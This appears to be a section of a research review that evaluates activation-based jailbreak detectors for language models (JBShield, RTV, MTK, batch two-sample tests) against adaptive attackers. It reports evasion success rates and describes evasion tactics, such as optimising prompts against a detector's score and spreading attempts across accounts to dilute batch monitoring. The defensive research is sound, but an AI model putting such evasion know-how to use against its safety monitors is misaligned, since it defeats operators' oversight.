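Premise 4 is that an attacker cannot bring an attack inside the distance threshold without losing its effect. Early evidence from language models went against it. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that attackers could evade Mahalanobis detectors on a model's raw activations (the thousands of internal numbers it computes for each token) by optimising against them. In 2026, two groups claimed to have made evasion much harder. One measures a few chosen quantities instead of raw activations, and the other replaces distances with the ranking of a prompt's neighbours. Each group tested its own detector against an attacker with full access to the model and the detector.

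### How JBShield failed

The first of these detectors was a response to the failure of an earlier one, JBShield. JBShield, which isn't a distance detector, measures two signals in a language model's internal values, one for harmful content and one for traces of a particular jailbreak technique. It flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers had tested it against attacks designed to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second, and reported that none succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

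Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar, in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked JBShield again with a better-designed method. Their attacker knew the model and the detector and could use up to 600 optimisation steps on each harmful request. In the strongest of five main settings, the attack produced a candidate prompt for 88 of the 100 requests, and 47 of those prompts (53.4%) passed the detector and obtained a harmful answer. JBShield also has a component that changes the model's internal values when it detects a jailbreak. With this switched on, the success rate was 30.7%.

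Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt didn't fix the problem. Between 43.6% and 64.1% of completed attacks still succeeded against it. The weakness was in the detection rule, because an attacker only has to get one of the two signals below its threshold to escape detection.

Attackers adapted to JBShield in both sets of tests, but they never succeeded in one and succeeded on about half of requests in the other. A low success rate can therefore mean that the detector is strong or that the attack is weak. The same uncertainty applies to test results for the detector that Derya and Sunar proposed next.

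### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar call their detector Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It relies on the *refusal direction*, a direction in a model's internal values that separates prompts the model tends to refuse from prompts it tends to answer. Engineers find this direction at each layer by subtracting the average values for one group from the average for the other.

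RTV works in four steps:

1. Take the model's internal values at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens of the prompt.
2. Measure how closely each of these 15 vectors lines up with the refusal direction at its layer, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 15 numbers are the prompt's *fingerprint*.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from the fingerprint to the average fingerprint of known harmless prompts, and to that of known harmful ones. Each group has its own covariance matrix.
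4. Flag the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

Plain harmful requests count as familiar, so RTV passes most of them and relies on the model to refuse them. Calibrating RTV needs no jailbreak prompts. Derya and Sunar used 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 100 harmful ones from HarmBench.

A short fingerprint makes the covariance much easier to estimate. With 15 coordinates and 100 prompts, sampling error inflates the average squared distance of new prompts by a factor of only about 1.2, even before the shrinkage that RTV applies. Detection of the attack on JBShield was at least 97% with 20 or more prompts per group, but fell to 79.3% with 10, when the covariance estimate became unreliable.

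In the main test, RTV had an AUROC of 0.995 on 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield. It caught all 164 at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, but only 133 (81.1%) at 1%. But Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how this attack appears in the model's internal values, so the attack doesn't count as unseen.

Nine other families are a better test of how far RTV generalises. The next table gives the share of each family's 50 prompts that RTV caught on Llama-3-8B at the 5% setting, alongside JBShield's published accuracy.

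| Family | What the attack does | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Combines a template with an optimised string | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack | Splits the request up inside a harmless-looking template | 100% | 97% |
| Puzzler | Conveys the request through indirect clues | 100% | 99% |
| Zulu | Translates the request | 100% | 99% |
| Base64 | Encodes the request | 100% | 97% |
| IJP | Uses jailbreaks collected from the internet | 96% | 91% |
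| GCG | Adds an optimised string | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable prompts by automated search | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR | Uses a second language model to rewrite the request | 58% | 77% |

The two columns probably don't measure quite the same thing, since neither 91% nor 77% of 50 prompts is a whole number. JBShield also had an advantage because its developers gave it examples of each family and specified which one to detect, while RTV used one fixed calibration throughout.

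RTV did best on attacks in conspicuous formats and worst on fluent prompts. Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR prompts have internal values close to those of harmless prompts, so premise 1 would fail for them. Like many earlier tests, this one included no harmless prompts in Zulu or Base64, so the perfect scores on those two families could partly reflect format. The 100 harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, like those used for calibration. RTV flagged 7 of them, and it could flag a larger share of harmless prompts from real users.

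### When the attacker knew about RTV

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of the fingerprint, the calibration figures and the threshold. They tried two versions of the attack on 100 requests each, again with a limit of 600 steps. An automated judge decided whether the answers were harmful.

| Attack and detector | Passed the detector and got a harmful answer | Average steps per request |
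|---|---|---|
| Original attack on JBShield | 53.4% of completed attacks | 39.6 |
| Original attack on RTV | 0% | 39.6 |
| First attack adapted to RTV | 4% | 526.4 |
| Second attack adapted to RTV | 7% | 514.5 |

The best attack on RTV took 13 times as many steps per request as the attack on JBShield. The gap is wider per success, at about 80 steps for JBShield and 7,350 for RTV, a ratio of about 90. But many of the steps against RTV went to requests that never succeeded. Successful runs of the second attack averaged only 181 steps, so an attacker who gave up earlier on the other requests would need considerably fewer steps per success. For the same reason, raising the limit above 600 steps would probably add few successes.

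With 100 requests, a measured rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. If the two attacks used the same requests and succeeded on different ones, an attacker who tried both would have succeeded on 11 requests.

### Do evading and succeeding conflict?

Derya and Sunar argue that these rates are low because the attacker's two aims conflict. To get the model to answer, the attacker must suppress the refusal signal, but to pass RTV, the attacker needs a fingerprint in which that signal looks normal. If they are right, the change that makes an attack work would also make it detectable, as premise 4 requires.

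However, the model answers harmless prompts. At layer 18, Derya and Sunar found positive values for harmless prompts, negative values for plain harmful ones and values near zero for the jailbreaks. A jailbreak that moved all the way to the harmless side would look harmless to RTV, and the model would presumably be more likely to answer it. At that layer, moving in the same direction seems to help an attack both evade RTV and get an answer. RTV catches attacks that have moved far enough to stop the refusal but not far enough to look harmless.

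The outcomes fit this reading better than they fit a conflict between evading detection and keeping an attack's effect. If evasion destroyed the effect, some prompts should have passed RTV and then failed to get an answer. Across 200 attempts, however, every prompt that passed also overcame the refusal. Derya and Sunar rightly cite this as evidence that evasion is the hard part. But the few attacks that got inside the threshold kept their effect, which premise 4 rules out.

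The low success rate is better explained by the attacker's need to control 15 measurements at once. Derya and Sunar found that the original attack had its intended effect at layer 18, but that the model's later processing pulled the values back towards those of harmful prompts by layer 32. Changing one layer gives an attacker only limited control over another. This makes a suitable prompt hard to find, but one may still exist, so the finding supports only the weaker form of premise 4, which concerns the effort an attack requires.

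On the original attack, a version of RTV using only layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.992 and caught 97.6% of prompts, almost as many as the full version. Derya and Sunar didn't report an adaptive attack on the one-layer version, so it is unknown how much the extra layers help RTV resist one.

### How much weight the 7% can bear

The test covered one model, Llama-3-8B, and one kind of attack, which adds an optimised string to a request. It did not cover attackers who can directly alter the model's internal vectors, though users of an ordinary chat service can't do that.

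A more practical gap is that an attacker doesn't have to optimise a string. RTV missed 21 of the 50 PAIR prompts, though none were written to evade it. If more than one in six of those 21 obtained a harmful answer from the model, PAIR would beat the 7% achieved by the attacker who knew everything about RTV. PAIR also doesn't need access to the model's internal values. The 7% therefore measures resistance to one way of adapting and can't serve as an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

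Derya and Sunar say that the attack was meant to move fingerprints towards those of harmless prompts, but the formula they print rewards moving them further away. This may only be a misprint. If the code had the same error, the attacker was pushing fingerprints in the wrong direction, and the 7% would be too low. The code was due for release only after peer review, so readers of the paper couldn't check.

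RTV withstood an attack that had worked against JBShield on about half of requests, and Derya and Sunar reported the attacks that got through. The evidence doesn't show that RTV is weak, but Derya and Sunar designed both the detector and the attack. JBShield's developers had also reported a reassuring result before somebody else attacked their detector.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe MTK, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues later tested independently, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that other detectors fail because each uses a fixed set of features, often from a single layer, and an attacker can make a jailbreak look ordinary on any fixed set of features. MTK instead follows a prompt through every layer and records which stored examples are its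 neighbours.

MTK stores 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt, finds the ten closest harmless ones and averages their positions in the list. If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If the 20 closest are malicious and the next ten are harmless, the harmless ones are at positions 21 to 30 and the average is 25.5.

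Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each prompt becomes a list of 32 averages. An *isolation forest* is trained on the lists from harmless prompts and flags unusual ones. It detects outliers by how easily random cuts separate them from the other data. Zhang and colleagues expected harmless prompts to have harmless neighbours at every layer. Jailbreaks tended to have malicious neighbours at some layers and to drift towards harmless ones at later layers, as the model moved towards complying.

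Using ranks removes the effect of scale, because doubling every distance leaves the order unchanged, but it also removes the information that premise 1 depends on. A prompt extremely far from all 1,600 examples still gets an ordinary average of 5.5 if the harmless examples are slightly closer than the malicious ones. MTK can detect such a prompt only if the prompt's neighbours change in an unusual way from layer to layer. In this respect, MTK is more like a contrastive score than a test for unfamiliarity.

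### The case against looking at a single layer

To support their argument, Zhang and colleagues attacked four earlier detectors on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested two of these, HiddenDetect and GradSafe. The other two are HSF, which applies a small classifier to the last layer, and SaP, which defines a region of safe values at one layer and flags anything outside it. Each attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and the thresholds were set for a 5% false-positive rate.

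| Detector | Attacks caught, Llama-2 | Attacks caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% |

This is strong evidence that an attacker who can optimise against a detector's score can usually defeat it. The evidence against single-layer distance detectors is weaker, because none of the four detectors measures Mahalanobis distance or distance to the nearest stored example. Zhang and colleagues use HiddenDetect to illustrate the danger of monitoring a single layer, but in their set-up HiddenDetect combines layers 16 to 29 and was still defeated. Attacking a version of MTK restricted to one layer would have directly tested their argument.

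### Did the attacker adapt to MTK?

The attacker adapted to MTK as well as to the language model, but only indirectly. These attacks calculate how a small change to the prompt would change the detector's score. That isn't possible for MTK because its score is based on ranks, which change in jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker three smoother substitutes for the score and ran each with nine settings that varied the weight given to evasion, using 1,000 optimisation steps per run.

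This makes the comparison with the other detectors uneven, because an attacker could optimise against those detectors' scores more directly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had warned image researchers about defences that seem strong mainly because the usual attack can't optimise against their scores. An attacker can find a better substitute for the score, or try many prompts and keep those that pass. Zhang and colleagues accept that a future attack might keep a prompt among harmless neighbours at every layer and still obtain a harmful answer.

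MTK caught an average of 85% of attacks across all 27 combinations on Llama-2. In seven of those combinations, MTK caught every prompt, but the attack obtained harmful answers at most 5% of the time. Without those seven, which no attacker would choose, the average is 80%.

The individual results are also uncertain because they may come from small samples. The paper describes a test set with 500 attack prompts, but for two of the three substitutes, 17 of the 18 detection rates match a whole number out of 21, which suggests that each setting used only about 21 prompts. If so, the 76% in the previous table is 16 out of 21, and the true rate could be between about 53% and 92%.

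With one of the substitutes, the attack showed the trade-off that premise 4 predicts. Raising the weight on evasion from its lowest to its highest setting cut the share of prompts that MTK caught from 80% to 29%, but it also cut the share that got harmful answers from 62% to 21%. With another substitute, extra weight on evasion made the attack fail without helping it evade MTK, which looks more like a poor attack than a trade-off.

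### A success rate that nobody measured

Zhang and colleagues summarise each test by multiplying the share of attacks that obtained a harmful answer by the share that MTK missed. On Llama-2 this gives 0.72 × 0.24, or 17%. The result equals the true rate of undetected successes only if evading the detector and obtaining an answer are independent.

Success and evading detection may well not be independent. In the test where 72% of prompts succeeded and 24% went undetected, the share that did both could be anything from zero to 24%. It would be 24% if every undetected prompt also succeeded, as happened with RTV. On Vicuna, the figure calculated by assuming independence is 13%, and the possible range is 3% to 15%. Counting the prompts that did both would have given the actual share.

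*TriScore* (2026), a study of an outlier detector for image classifiers, reports this joint rate directly. The rate depended heavily on how the attack balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector. For one network, 16.3% of images did both when the attack ignored the detector. The share rose to 99.3% with a moderate weight on evasion and fell to 21.6% with a very heavy one. A tester who tried only the very heavy weight would have concluded that the detector worked well.

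The tests of RTV and MTK may have a version of this error. In both, the most successful attack used the lightest weight on evasion that the testers tried, so an even lighter weight might have worked better.

### The tests side by side

The next table shows, for each detector, the best attack reported in its paper's main comparison. In every completed test, the attacker had full access to the protected model and the detector. For tests on two models, the Llama-2 result comes first.

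| Detector | Model | Steps allowed | What the outcome measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Llama-3-8B | 600 | Undetected and harmful, share of completed attacks | 53.4% |
| RTV | Llama-3-8B | 600 | Undetected and harmful, share of requests | 7% |
| HiddenDetect | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | Not given with the results | Success rate multiplied by share missed | 78%, 90% |
| SaP | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | Not given with the results | Same product | 62%, 92% |
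| HSF | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | Not given with the results | Same product | 48%, 90% |
| GradSafe | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | Not given with the results | Same product | 50%, 81% |
| MTK | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | 1,000 | Same product | 17%, 13% |
| AdaptiveGuard | – | – | – | No adaptive test found |
| T3 | – | – | – | No adaptive test found |

Another of the three substitutes reached 19% against MTK in the full set of runs, so the 17% is slightly below the worst case. The table can't show whether RTV is stronger than MTK, because the models, attacks and measures all differ. The thresholds allowed false-positive rates of about 5%. At 1%, MTK caught 74% of ordinary optimised-string attacks in its developers' test, and far fewer attacks on average in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests. Neither group reported an adaptive attack at 1%.

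Nobody appears to have published a test of AdaptiveGuard or T3 against adaptive attackers, though these two detectors' results on unfamiliar attacks made premise 4 appealing. Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on fixed attacks, and Ganguly and colleagues did the same with T3. The "adaptive" in AdaptiveGuard means that the guardrail updates itself. An attacker who evaded AdaptiveGuard's distance detector would also avoid triggering an update.

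We can't infer from RTV's results how well AdaptiveGuard and T3 would detect attacks from adaptive attackers. RTV measures distance in the protected model, along a direction tied to refusal. AdaptiveGuard and T3 measure it in separate networks, where nothing connects a prompt's distance to whether the protected model will answer. An attacker would have to find a prompt that gets past the separate network and that the protected model also answers. This could make the search harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

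### Repeated attempts and batches of traffic

All these tests gave the attacker complete access. Most attackers have less, but they can keep trying. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, cites a finding by Davies and colleagues (2026) that attackers who repeatedly revise a jailbreak using only the system's responses can evade even the strongest filters that judge one prompt at a time. Because such a filter judges each prompt separately, it may pass a thousand slightly odd prompts that together would be very unlikely in ordinary traffic.

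The proposed answer is a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. It compares the language model's internal values for a reference set of prompts known to contain no attacks with those for a batch of recent traffic. It returns a score for how unusual the batch is and the features that differ most, which could help an analyst find the attacks. The test is *adaptive* because it searches for the difference instead of a fixed pattern, and *calibrated* so that its false-alarm rate is known when nothing has changed.

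A simplified calculation shows why testing prompts in batches helps. Suppose attacks are shifted by one standard deviation in a single known direction. A filter that judges prompts one at a time, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would catch about 9% of them. If attacks make up 1% of a batch of 100,000 prompts, they shift the batch's average by 0.01 standard deviations, while random variation typically shifts it by about 0.003 standard deviations. A test of the average with the same 1% false-positive rate would detect that the batch contains attacks about 80% of the time.

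This advantage quickly disappears as attacks become a smaller share of the batch. If attacks are 0.1% of the same batch, the test detects them about 2% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm. Detecting them 80% of the time again would take a batch 100 times larger. An actual test also has to find the direction of the shift, which makes detection harder than in this calculation.

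Testing large batches still depends on a form of premise 3. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations could just as easily come from students preparing for exams or from a new group of customers, and the test would raise an alarm for these as often as for attacks. The test stays calibrated only while ordinary traffic resembles the reference set. Comparing traffic from the same hour or the same group of customers might reduce the problem, but it would make the batches smaller.

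An alarm about a batch also doesn't identify which prompts to block. By the time enough traffic has accumulated to raise one, the model may already have answered a successful attack. An attacker can also slow down or spread attempts across accounts and days to keep the share of attacks in each batch low. Nayan and colleagues' AdvGuard partly counters this by linking similar queries from the same user, though an attacker with many accounts could weaken those links.

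Batch testing gives the least protection against the attackers in the RTV and MTK tests. Someone with a copy of the model and the detector can run all 600 or 1,000 optimisation steps on their own computer and send the service only the finished prompt, so the operator would never see the failed attempts. Batch testing is most useful when the attacker has to learn by sending prompts to the service, which is more likely if the operator keeps the model and the detector's parameters private.

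Evidence for the method is still limited. The ICML abstract reports significantly better detection than standard two-sample tests on a collection called llama3-jailbreaks, but it doesn't give detection rates or batch sizes, or describe an attacker who adapts to the test.

It does report that the jailbreaks fell into two groups, those that wrap a request in a scaffold and those that ask directly, and that the two groups differed from ordinary prompts in nearly perpendicular directions. The abstract presents this as evidence that no single direction governs refusal. If that is right, a detector like RTV, which measures alignment with only one refusal direction at each layer, could miss attacks that act mainly along another. We can't tell from Derya and Sunar's figures whether this is why RTV missed so many PAIR prompts, but measuring those prompts along both directions would be a simple way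 to find out.
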